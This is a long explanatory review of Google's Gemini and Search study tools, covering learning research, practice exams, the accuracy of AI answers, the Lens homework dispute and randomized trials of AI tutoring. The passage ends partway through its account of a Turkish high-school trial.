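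Spacing means spreading practice over time. Cepeda and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught more than 1,300 people obscure facts, had them review the facts after gaps of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. The best gap depended on how long people needed to remember. For a test one week after the review, the best gap was about one and a half to three days, or 20% to 40% of the week. For a test a year later, it was about three to five weeks, or 5% to 10% of the year.

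Study notebooks apply retrieval practice and feedback fairly directly. Students take quizzes before, during and after the lessons, and the quizzes concentrate on what they get wrong. The notebooks seem weaker on spacing. Walport describes a dashboard that ranks lessons by priority, but doesn't say whether the ranking considers how long ago the student last practised each topic. If the dashboard stops showing one of Dana's strengths in September, she could forget the topic by December while it is still labelled a strength. She can fix this by retaking old quizzes every few weeks.

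Flashcards in Gemini Notebook now come closest to combining all three. The student tries to remember the answer, turns the card over and marks it "Got it!" or "Missed it!", as Google's *Generate Flashcards or Quizzes in Gemini Notebook* describes. An "Explain" button gives more detail. The November reminders add spacing, but only for students who set them up, and at intervals they choose. Students also judge their own answers, and they tend to stop studying a card too soon. Kornell and Bjork (2008) let students remove flashcards they thought they knew, and found that they learned slightly less as a result.

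Guided Learning gives Dana retrieval practice when it asks her to recall something she has already studied, but less so when the idea is new to her. Quizzes in the Gemini app include a Hint button, according to Google's *Create quizzes, flashcards, practice tests & more in Gemini Apps*. Dana loses some of the benefit of retrieval practice if she presses it before trying to remember the answer. Visualizations and Deep Research mainly present new information, but she can turn the titration simulation into practice by sketching the curve from memory before she moves the slider.

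## Study tools in Google Search and practice for standardized tests

Students can find similar study tools in Google Search without opening the Gemini app. On 19 August, Google announced five of them, which work through AI Overviews, AI Mode or Google Lens. Verma doesn't say that any of them requires a paid plan.

### The five Search features

A student who searches for "ph scale" can get an interactive visual in the AI Overview. In *Google Search is adding Gemini Notebook and 3D visual tools*, Payne (2026) describes it as a slider that shows how acidity changes. If the student then asks where citrus fruits fall on the scale, AI Mode makes a new visual. As in the Gemini app, the model writes these visuals on request, so a correct one can still leave out something important, such as the fact that each step on the pH scale is a tenfold change in acidity. Lemon juice, with a pH of about 2, and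 orange juice, at about 3.5, look close together on a scale of 0 to 14, but the lemon juice is about 30 times as acidic.

A student can get a practice quiz by typing a request into the search box, such as one for common SAT vocabulary. Search returns questions she can answer on the page, explains each response, and links to further reading. In January, Google's *New AI Tools to Support India’s Next Generation* (2026) described how AI Mode could make quizzes from class notes in Canvas, a side panel for drafting documents. The August version takes fewer steps than the one in Canvas.

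The Lens feature is for problems on paper. Suppose a student solving 3(x − 2) = 12 writes 3x − 2 = 12 on the next line and gets x = 14/3. She opens the Google app on her phone, taps the camera icon and photographs her work. The new version of Lens is supposed to find the line where she forgot to multiply the 2 by 3, explain the mistake and coach her from there, instead of only giving the correct answer, x = 6. She can ask follow-up questions in AI Mode. Verma doesn't explain how much of the solution Lens would reveal if she photographed a worksheet she hadn't started.

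Students can store course slides, a syllabus and web articles in a notebook in AI Mode, which uses them to answer questions. Notebooks they have already made in the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook appear automatically. They can also add old AI Mode conversations as sources, but this is a little risky because a mistake in one of them could reappear in later answers as if it came from the course.

The last feature makes study documents. For example, a student can upload lecture slides and a photo of her handwritten notes and ask for a one-page summary. AI Mode returns a document, slide presentation, spreadsheet or plain text file. This saves copying and pasting, though drafting the page from memory first would give her some retrieval practice.

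| Feature | Where it works | Countries and languages | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive visuals | AI Mode and AI Overviews | worldwide, in English | in AI Mode since August; gradual rollout in AI Overviews |
| Practice quizzes | AI Mode and AI Overviews | worldwide, in English | available since August |
| Lens coaching | Google app on Android and iOS | worldwide, in English | promised for the weeks after 19 August; arrival unconfirmed |
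| Notebooks | AI Mode | more than 180 countries, in English at first; not the European Economic Area | rollout began in August |
| Study documents | AI Mode | worldwide, in English | available since August; promised for AI Overviews |

### Short quizzes and full-length practice exams

Search can make quizzes for nine standardized exams or families of exams. Four companies supply material for them: The Princeton Review in the United States, Careers360 and PhysicsWallah in India, and Akira Enem in Brazil. Google also offers full-length practice exams for some of the nine in the Gemini app.

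| Exam | Who takes it | Full-length practice in the Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | applicants to US colleges | since January 2026, with The Princeton Review |
| ACT | applicants to US colleges | promised in June, with The Princeton Review |
| AP | US high-school students seeking college credit | only quizzes announced |
| GRE | applicants to graduate school | promised in June, with The Princeton Review |
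| LSAT | applicants to law school | only quizzes announced |
| MCAT | applicants to medical school | only quizzes announced |
| JEE | applicants to Indian engineering colleges | JEE Main since January 2026, with PhysicsWallah and Careers360 |
| NEET | applicants to Indian medical colleges | since April 2026, with PhysicsWallah and Careers360 |
| ENEM | applicants to Brazilian universities | promised in June, with Akira Enem |

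A quiz in Search covers whatever the student asks for and may take a few minutes. A practice exam is much more like the real test. The SAT has 98 questions and lasts two hours and 14 minutes, so a student who does well on a vocabulary quiz may still run out of time or start misreading questions near the end.

A student starts a practice exam by telling Gemini, "I want to take a practice SAT test." Afterwards, Gemini gives a score and breaks the result down by skill, according to Shen's *5 ways Gemini can help students work smarter* (2026). The student can ask it to explain missed questions or write a study plan. The exams are free, and Google's *Keep your SAT prep on track with practice tests in Gemini* (2026) still advertised them as free the day before the student offer began.

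The full-length practice exams are mostly useful to people who can't claim the free year. A 17-year-old preparing for the SAT is too young and isn't in college yet. College students are more likely to be preparing for the GRE, LSAT or MCAT. In June, Kirtikar and Walport promised a full-length GRE within weeks, but it's unclear whether it had arrived by December. Google has announced only quizzes for the LSAT and MCAT.

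Language further limits who can use these tools. Google offers its NEET UG practice tests only in English (*Prepare for the NEET UG with practice tests in Gemini*, 2026), although candidates can take the real exam in 13 languages. Verma also announced the Search quizzes as available in English, which suits ENEM poorly because Brazilians take that exam in Portuguese.

It's also hard to tell how closely Google's questions match those on the real exams. Walport (2026), in *Prep for the SAT with practice tests in Gemini*, writes that "rigorously vetted content" from The Princeton Review helps the practice material resemble the exam. Gemini could be reproducing the company's questions or writing new ones modelled on them. If it writes new ones, experts may have approved the company's questions but not the ones students see. TechRadar's *Gemini now offers full-length SAT practice tests* repeats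 Google's description without testing it, and no outside comparison with the real exams seems to have appeared.

The digital SAT is adaptive: the second half of each section is harder or easier depending on how the student did in the first half. Shen writes that the practice test "mirrors the real digital SAT structure" but doesn't mention adaptation. If Gemini gives everyone the same second half, its scores could be off for strong and weak students even when every question is good. The College Board, which runs the SAT, offers free adaptive practice tests in its Bluebook app. Bluebook is probably the better choice for a student who wants to predict her score, though she could still ask Gemini to explain the questions she missed.

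### How much practice tests raise scores

Nobody appears to have measured how Google's practice exams affect scores, but researchers have studied practice tests in general for decades. *Effects of Practice on Aptitude and Achievement Test Scores* (Kulik et al., 1984) combined the results of 40 studies. Students who had taken a practice test scored 0.42 standard deviations higher when the real test was identical to it, and 0.23 higher when the real test was a parallel version with different questions. The lower figure is the relevant one for the SAT, because students normally don't see the same test twice. One standard deviation on the SAT is a little over 200 points, so the gain is roughly 50 points on a scale from 400 to 1600.

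Hausknecht and colleagues found a similar average gain, 0.26 SD, in *Retesting in Selection* (2007), which combined 50 studies with more than 134,000 participants who took a cognitive ability test more than once. The gains were larger when people also had coaching. Some of this improvement comes from knowing the format and pacing better, which helps students who need a score but doesn't teach them mathematics they may need later.

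Research specifically on SAT preparation suggests a smaller benefit. In a 2009 review, *Preparation for College Admission Exams*, Briggs put the average effect of commercial coaching at about 30 points. Most of the studies compared students who had chosen coaching with similar students who hadn't, many of whom had prepared on their own. The 30 points are therefore mostly the benefit of coaching over ordinary preparation. That is also the fairer comparison for Gemini, since anyone with a laptop can already take the College Board's free practice tests.

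People also cite a much larger gain from a 2017 report by the College Board and Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online. The report covered nearly 250,000 students who took the SAT after taking the PSAT, a practice version. Those who spent at least 20 hours on Khan Academy's free SAT course gained 115 points on average, while those who didn't use it gained about 60. Only the difference of 55 points could be due to the course. The true effect is likely smaller, because students who put in 20 hours are probably more motivated than the rest.

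On this evidence, a student who has never tried a full SAT might gain a few dozen points from practising with Gemini, and one who has already worked through several official tests might gain very little. A gain of a few dozen points is also hard to detect in one student's results. The College Board treats a total score as accurate to within about 40 points either way, so a rise from 1210 to 1240 may be normal variation between test days.

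### How often AI answers in Search are wrong

AI Overviews were correct about 91% of the time in the largest published test of their accuracy on general facts. Oumi, a company that sells software for building AI models, ran the test for the New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions with known answers. Its software typed each question into Google and saved the AI Overview and the passages it cited. It then had other AI models judge whether the answer was right and whether the passages supported it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

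The citations got worse over the same period. Among correct answers, the share that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In the later round, 39% of all AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Many of the unsupported statements were presumably true, but a student who clicks the link to check one may not find it on the page.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people really search for. The second objection seems fair, because SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and many are obscure. For example, one AI Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, an error that will affect few students' marks. Google has a corrected version of the questions, but Oumi notes that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points,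 so errors in the answer key probably don't explain many of the wrong answers. The AI judges also make mistakes, although Oumi checked a small sample by hand. For ordinary textbook facts, the error rate is probably well below 9%, and Google has replaced the model since February.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two features in 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from a single website and shows near the top of the page. When one appeared alongside an AI Overview, the two were inconsistent in about a third of cases.

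There doesn't seem to be a comparable error rate for AI Mode, which handles the longer questions that students ask about coursework. The closest evidence is *Google Search* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children. Its testers used accounts set up as children's from 19 May to 1 July. They found that both AI Mode and AI Overviews could give a different answer when they repeated a search, and that wrong answers were worded as confidently as correct ones. Repeating a search is therefore an easy way to catch some errors, but it won't catch one that the model makes every time.

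Even if only 2% of answers to textbook questions are wrong, a student who looks up 30 facts for an exam has about a 45% chance of picking up at least one false one (1 − 0.98³⁰), assuming the errors are independent. A student who knows the subject well will often notice that the answer conflicts with her textbook and take a minute to check, while a weaker student may copy the error into her notes.

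In NEET, for example, a correct answer earns four marks, a wrong one loses one, and a blank scores zero. A candidate who confidently gives a wrong answer because she learned a false fact from an AI Overview loses one mark and finishes five marks lower than if she had learned the right fact. If she had not looked it up and had known she was unsure, she could have left the question blank and lost nothing. In a crowded part of the national ranking, five marks can separate thousands of candidates.

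### Lens and copied homework

Some teachers object to Lens because photographing a problem takes less effort than typing it out. A student who wants only the answer can get it without reading the question carefully, and then learns little from the homework. Teachers' complaints about this became a public dispute in September 2025, over a button in Google's Chrome browser.

Google released Chrome's "Homework Help" button on 2 September. According to Emory University's *What is Google’s “Homework Help”?* (2025), Chrome already had a Lens button in its address bar and relabelled it "Homework Help" when it detected a course on Canvas, software that many universities use for assignments and quizzes. The Washington Post's *Teachers got mad about a cheat button in Chrome* (2025) describes a student who presses the button during an online quiz and sees an AI Overview suggest "choice B". Emory found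 that the tool seemed accurate on mathematics and general-knowledge multiple-choice questions, but less accurate on matching and open-ended questions.

Several universities warned their staff. Google paused the button later that month, after the newspaper asked about it, but didn't promise to keep it off. According to *Google Lens Homework Help feature update* (2025), Google told D2L that the button had been a test. Google's spokesman said that students valued visual ways of learning and that the company was testing easier access to Lens.

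No one knows how much cheating the button caused. The Washington Post found no public reports of students using it to cheat, though the term had only just begun. A case involving Lens itself came to light that November. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting A's* (2025) describes a Los Angeles teacher whose struggling students began to do well on digital tests. One of them then showed him how Lens could read a question on the screen and answer it. This is one teacher's account, with no comparison group, but the method clearly works. Students could also have photographed the questions for another company's chatbot, so removing the button made copying less convenient but did not prevent it.

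Universities can do little about Lens through software. Administrators can turn it off in Chrome only for accounts they manage, and most college students use their own laptops. Emory suggested LockDown Browser, which restricts what students can do on their computers during a quiz, but warned that it doesn't work for ordinary Canvas assignments or stop anyone from using a second device. A student can still point a phone at the laptop. Emory concluded that only supervision really solves the problem for tests.

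The coaching Google announced in August would partly answer the objection, since a student who gets a hint still has to finish the problem. But Verma describes it only for the Google app on phones, while the dispute was about Chrome on laptops. Google's undated page *Get homework help in Chrome* still tells users to right-click, choose Lens and select a problem "to learn how to solve it". Even on a phone, the student can continue to AI Mode, which completed every homework assignment that Common Sense Media's testers gave it.

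In November, Google announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) that it was bringing Guided Learning to Search for schools. Guided Learning will start automatically when Search recognizes certain kinds of homework question from a student account. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's example of a student who pastes in a physics problem. The student gets coaching where she would otherwise find the answer, without having to choose it. Google planned to start with a pilot in selected US schools later that month. The pilot doesn't cover the personal accounts that college students use for the free year.

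Google will also turn off Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search on the accounts of students below college level until their school turns them on. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date. Schools that reject the AI tools will also lose ordinary Google Search on those accounts, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). A high-school student at such a school could still use a personal account at home to take Google's practice SAT and photograph her homework.

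## Google's own trials of its AI tutor

Google's main evidence for Guided Learning is a randomized trial in Sierra Leone, where classes that used it in mathematics lessons did better on an unaided test than classes that didn't. An earlier trial in the UK tested a related Google model, with human tutors checking every message. Both trials involved teenagers at school. Google doesn't seem to have published a trial of college students using Gemini on their own.

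### The Sierra Leone trial

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, classes were randomly assigned to use Guided Learning or continue with ordinary lessons.

The researchers asked teachers in the Gemini classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours in all. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, the class discussed it, and the teacher summed up. One pupil typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles next time. Teachers wrote the opening prompts for pupils to type in. Google had set up the accounts so pupils couldn't leave Guided Learning, and each school had a field monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems.

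Oxford MeasurEd, an outside consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half the questions covered that term's topics and half covered broader or earlier material, so the tests went beyond what pupils had studied with Gemini.

Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations (SD) higher on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% interval for the true effect is wide, from close to zero (0.027 SD) to nearly half a standard deviation (0.488 SD), because the trial randomly assigned 48 whole classes rather than 1,763 individual pupils, and everyone in a class shares a teacher.

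For pupils who completed at least 12 hours, the report estimates a gain of 0.380 SD (0.040 to 0.719). About 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes did, and the researchers in effect divided the overall gain by that share. This treats a pupil who attended for 11 hours as having gained nothing, so 0.38 is probably too high. The report also gives a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, or only about 0.19 SD over 12 hours. That figure comes from the same overall gain and assumes that every hour adds the same amount, so it isn't evidence that longer use brings bigger gains.

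The trial's analysis plan, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, lists two calculations to read "jointly as the main results". One adjusts for pupils' scores before the trial and gives the 0.258 SD. The other compares only the final scores, so it can include 214 pupils who joined late. It gives 0.216 SD, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 0.49. The report puts this second estimate in an appendix. It's reasonable to prefer the first, since the two are close and adjusting for earlier scores usually makes a result more precise. But the main text doesn't mention that the second result was not statistically significant.

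### Which pupils gained

All of the gain came from grade 8, where pupils with Gemini scored about 0.35 SD higher than those without it. In grade 7, pupils with Gemini scored slightly lower, by 0.08 SD, but only 16 of the classes were in that grade, too few to conclude that Gemini did harm. Google didn't mention the difference in either of its public posts about the trial.

Stronger pupils also gained more. On the report's estimates, a pupil with an average score before the trial gained 0.25 SD. One who started 1 SD higher gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started 1 SD lower gained about 0.05 SD.

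The reason isn't clear. In focus groups, 11 teachers said that poor reading and writing held pupils back, and three said Gemini's replies were too long. But the gain didn't vary detectably with pupils' reading scores. Nine teachers described pairing strong pupils with weaker ones, so the stronger partner may have done more of the thinking. The researchers couldn't check this because pupils shared devices, which made it impossible to match chats to individual pupils' test scores.

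Pupils rarely asked Gemini just for answers. The researchers had a small Gemini model sort 7,421 conversations by what pupils wanted. Weighted by length, 91.4% were attempts to build skills or understanding, and 5.0% to get a solution. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76.4% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2.1%. In the first week, though, a quarter of the chat was about getting solutions. These pupils were typing prompts their teacher had written while the teacher walked around the room, and they couldn't switch to ordinary Gemini, so their chats are weak evidence of what a college student would do the night before a deadline.

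### "1.2 to 1.7 years" of progress

The most quotable number from the trial is a conversion. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, writes that the gain represents "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". To get this, the researchers compared it with what pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically learn in a year. Their figures imply a typical year of about 0.15 to 0.21 SD:

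0.258 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.2 years

0.258 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.7 years

The same gain looks more impressive where pupils normally learn less in a year. In a school system where they normally gain 0.4 SD a year, 0.258 SD would be about eight months of progress. In the trial, the Gemini classes pulled ahead of comparison classes whose average score hardly changed over the term (+0.007 SD). That is valuable, but it doesn't mean the Gemini classes covered more than a year of the syllabus in eight weeks.

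The range of 1.2 to 1.7 also leaves out the trial's uncertainty. Converting the whole 95% interval the same way gives a range from about seven weeks to more than three years.

*DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), an unsigned commentary from The Context, likewise warns against expecting the same number of years elsewhere. It argues that the effect would typically shrink where pupils start from a higher level and the comparison group is also improving quickly. Those conditions fit most American colleges better than they fit these schools. The move from the 50th percentile to the 60th is a safer summary, though it too applies only to pupils like these.

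### The Eedi trial in UK classrooms

Google's LearnLM Team ran its earlier trial with Eedi, a company whose online mathematics platform is used in hundreds of UK secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 took part at five schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025.

When a pupil got the first question in a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 pupils, this was a pre-written hint about that mistake. The other 74 entered a text chat. Each chat was randomly assigned to either a human tutor working alone or one supervising LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained for teaching. The supervising tutor could send the model's draft unchanged, edit it or replace it. The pupil then tried the same question again.

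| Share of pupils who | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human supervisor | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the hint at correcting the mistake. Supervised LearnLM probably also beat human tutors on the next unit, but that result isn't conclusive. The gap was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Eedi nevertheless announced that tutoring of this kind "outperforms human only support".

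The researchers describe the result as "more durable" understanding, but they measured it with a single question at the start of the next unit, which a pupil might reach in the same lesson. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure the long-term effect of either kind of tutoring, because the same pupils had both.

The trial had no group in which LearnLM taught alone, so the results apply to the model working with an experienced teacher. Tutors changed about a quarter of the model's 3,617 drafts. At that rate, if the changes were spread evenly, about 95% of chats with ten messages from the model would include at least one change.

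Pacing was the most common reason for tutors' edits, at 44%. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience, and one tutor said pupils often became frustrated and lost all interest in the question. Tutors stepped in to move the conversation on, but a college student using Guided Learning has no human tutor to notice the problem.

Factual errors were rare, with only five in all the drafts. But the platform helped LearnLM by supplying the full question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. A student who pastes in a problem from a worksheet gives Gemini much less information. The researchers warn that the result offers limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature, where questions often have no single right answer.

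### Google's other studies with students

Google has two more trials of Guided Learning under way or awaiting results, both with Fab AI at City Montessori School in Lucknow, India. The first, registered by Valdes Aspillaga (2025), covered mathematics in grades 8 and 9. It was planned for 100 classes and about 4,150 pupils, with lessons due to end by 20 February 2026.

No test scores from that trial seem to have appeared more than nine months later, while the Sierra Leone report came out about five months after the last lesson. The delay may have an ordinary explanation, but if companies publish good results sooner than bad ones, early readers will get too favorable an impression.

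Some partial results are public. City Montessori School says its manager presented findings at a Google event in January, before the lessons were due to end. Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* reported that pupils tried to develop their understanding in nearly three out of four conversations. That is well below the 91% in Sierra Leone, if Google counted the same way in both places.

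The second Indian trial is much larger, with a planned 240 physics and chemistry classes and about 9,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026). It should be able to detect an average effect of about 0.14 SD. Fab AI also plans to check whether weaker pupils benefit. The lessons were due to end in September, but the team did not register the trial until 20 August, four months after the lessons had begun.

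In 2025 Google also tested Learn Your Way, a tool that rewrites textbook chapters to suit a reader's school grade and interests and adds quizzes. Sixty teenagers from the Chicago area studied a chapter on the adolescent brain for up to 40 minutes, half with Learn Your Way and half with an ordinary digital version. On a test a few days later, the Learn Your Way group averaged 78% and the other group 67%. With about 30 people in each group, chance could account for a fair amount of the difference. The quizzes, a form of retrieval practice, might also explain much of it.

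A study at the Don Bosco schools in northern Italy provides weaker evidence. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* describes 700 educators using Gemini to prepare materials for 9,000 students. Teachers judged that 80% to 99% of the students in each class had mastered the planned skills. Google doesn't mention a comparison group, so readers can't tell how many would have mastered them without Gemini.

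### How far to trust a company's own trials

Google has an interest in finding that its tutor works, and one of its employees led the writing of the Sierra Leone report. The risk of bias was limited because classes were assigned at random, an outside body set and scored the tests, and Fab AI led the evaluation. The report's appendix also includes results that aren't favorable to Google, such as those for grade 7.

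The team also preregistered the trial, meaning it published its plan in advance so that nobody could pick the most favourable analysis afterwards. This protection was good but not perfect, because the plan later changed. When Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered the trial, they expected 81 classes and about 4,000 pupils. By January 2026, after the pupils had taken their final test, Khawar and colleagues had revised this to 48 classes and uploaded a new analysis plan. Fab AI writes that it completed the new plan before it had access to the test scores.

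The main reason for the smaller trial seems innocent. Pupils under 13 couldn't use Gemini, so the researchers left out classes with many younger pupils. But Gemini didn't help in grade 7, and the number of grade 7 classes fell from 44 to 16. If the trial had kept its planned classes and the effect in each grade had been the same, the average effect would have been only about 0.12 SD, though the excluded classes might have responded differently.

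Google's publicity describes the results less carefully than the report does. In its May post, Google wrote that pupils significantly improved their mastery of "fractions, exponents and prime numbers". The researchers had planned to measure progress in separate areas of mathematics, but dropped the plan because the test had too few questions on each. Ghahramani contrasts the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours with the 5% who typically use voluntary educational software as intended, but the pupils in the trial were in timetabled lessons, and the researchers counted their hours from attendance records.

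The trials have received little outside scrutiny so far. Fab AI promised to publish its analysis code, but by late May 2026 neither the code nor the pupils' data was public. A reader commenting on Craig's Eedi newsletter *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* pointed out that the intervals for LearnLM and human tutors overlapped. The comments also raised the issues of peer review and the companies' interest in a good result. Overlapping intervals don't by themselves rule out a real difference, but the direct comparison was also inconclusive.

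### From a classroom to a student alone

Kirtikar and Walport, writing for Google, called Guided Learning "proven to drive positive learning outcomes". The researchers behind the Sierra Leone trial are more cautious. They write that the intervention "is not a technological fix" and that the teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini. They also put off any extensive interpretation until they have more evidence. Google Cloud's wording on a product page, "shown to boost learning outcomes in math for Sierra Leone students", is narrower and closer to what the trial found.

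Even the narrower claim is about a whole package. The Gemini classes got devices, planned lessons, work in pairs and class discussions as well as Guided Learning. Thirteen teachers also mentioned using Gemini to prepare lessons. The comparison classes carried on as usual, so the trial can't separate Gemini's contribution from the rest. A college student who claims the free year gets the software without most of the package:

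| | Sierra Leone trial | Eedi trial | College student with the free year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the task | teacher | Eedi's platform | student |
| Sets the hours | school timetable | school timetable | student |
| Notices when tutoring goes wrong | teacher, sometimes | tutor, before each message | student, if anyone |
| Can switch to direct answers | no | no | yes |

In Sierra Leone, Gemini sometimes went off topic. One teacher said it moved on to angles during a lesson on whole numbers, and the teacher had to tell pupils to type in the topic again. Someone learning alone may not notice when the tutor goes off what the exam will cover.

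Low use could matter even more. If 5% of the students who claim the plan spent 12 hours with Guided Learning and gained 0.38 SD each, while the rest never opened it, the average gain across all claimants would be 0.019 SD. No university would notice that in its exam results. The 5% figure could be too low because Gemini is more popular than most educational software, but students still have to choose Guided Learning and keep using it.

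A motivated college student might also get more out of the tutor. Nine teachers in Sierra Leone complained about unreliable internet or power, and many pupils struggled to read or type, while most college students have their own laptop and read fluently. If stronger students gain more in college as well, one who sticks with the questions for a whole term might do better than the average pupil in the trial. This is a guess, because nobody has tested it with Guided Learning.

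The trials provide even less evidence about the subscription. Pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini's Pro models, so the tutor Google tested may be closer to AI Pro than to free Gemini. But the researchers compared that tutor with ordinary lessons, not with Guided Learning on a lighter model, so their results can't show whether the better model would improve marks.

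## Experiments by outside researchers on students given AI

In the experiment most like Google's offer, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave college students an ordinary chatbot and let them decide how to use it. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students with ChatGPT learned more in one study session than students without it, and were probably still ahead a week later. Other researchers have found no gain from similar chatbots, and one well-known trial found a loss.

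### One study session with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly assigned students either to a lab with a logged-in ChatGPT account, which ran GPT-4o, or to a lab where the rules allowed Google and Wikipedia but no AI.

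Everyone then took a five-question test without any help. About a week later they came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without AI. The researchers hadn't told them to expect this, and nobody reported studying for it.

Students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and access to AI raised that by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD). A week later, students without AI got 50.0% right, and those who had been given access scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD). The later result is less certain, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.44 SD. Students given access also wrote better essays unaided, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty.

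These figures are averages over everyone who was allowed to use AI, including the about 30% who never used the account. For those who did, the estimated gains were 0.41 SD immediately and 0.30 SD a week later.

On the first test, though, students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules by looking things up, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Leaving out everyone who later admitted to it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. No one seems to have cheated on the second test a week later, so its smaller gain is probably more reliable.

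Both groups studied for about the same time, but students with AI spent a little less of it writing and a little more reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more. The students without AI guessed, on average, that ChatGPT would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual gain.

A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted students by whether they had asked ChatGPT to help them understand (tutor use), to do the writing (delegation), or both. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who had no AI.

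| | Students | First test | Essay written with AI | Test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor use | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Delegation | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The students who delegated handed in much better essays, but a week later they had no advantage left. Only seven students delegated, and it was their choice, so they may have cared less about the topic from the start. Their negative test score could easily be due to chance, but the fall in their essay scores was so large that chance is a less likely explanation.

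Students who asked ChatGPT for explanations and also had it do some of the writing did about as well a week later as those who only asked for explanations. This suggests that letting AI write isn't always harmful.

### No gain in Nottingham

In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) found no overall effect in a larger experiment with 572 students at the University of Nottingham. Students had 15 minutes for a written lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes for practice questions, then took a 15-question exam with no help. During the practice, one group could browse the web without AI, a second had ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT plus short written advice on using it to learn.

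Contractor and Reyes converted the results to standard deviations (SD). ChatGPT alone changed exam scores by +0.04 SD and ChatGPT with advice by −0.12 SD, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson had predicted in their plan for the experiment, *AI in the Classroom* (2024), that unguided AI would lower scores and guided AI would produce the best ones. Neither prediction was correct on average. They were closer in predicting that women with high grades would gain the most from guided AI. The effects on men and on students with lower grades were weaker and sometimes negative.

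Timing may be one reason ChatGPT helped at Middlebury but not in Nottingham. The Middlebury students had it while they were first learning the topic, when an explanation is most useful. The Nottingham students had already finished their lesson and had only the exercises left.

ChatGPT also replaced different work in the two experiments. At Middlebury, it mostly replaced some of the time students spent writing. In Nottingham, students with AI attempted fewer practice questions, which were probably the best preparation for the exam. A chatbot may also help less with Esperanto, because students who understand a word ending still have to memorize it.

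Money may also be part of the explanation. Under the plan for the Nottingham experiment, students would get £7 for answering at least 20 practice questions correctly, by any method, and £1 for each correct exam answer. A student could therefore earn as much by pasting practice questions into ChatGPT as by getting seven exam answers right. Students who did more pasting attempted more questions and did worse on the exam. But Middlebury students also had a reason to delegate, because a better essay earned them more tickets in a cash lottery, so the payments can't be the whole explanation.

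The difference between the two results for ordinary ChatGPT, about 0.24 SD, may also be due to chance. More than one time in ten, two experiments with the same true effect and groups of these sizes would differ by at least that much.

### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

Much of the argument about AI and learning goes back to a trial in Turkey in autumn 2023, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave GPT-4 to nearly a thousand high-school students in mathematics, who did much better on practice problems while they had it. When the researchers took GPT-4 away, students who had used an ordinary chat version did worse than students who had never had AI.

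The trial covered about 50 classes, each of which had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely matched one of the practice problems. Only the practice differed between classes:

- Some classes had their notes and textbook.
- Some had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT.
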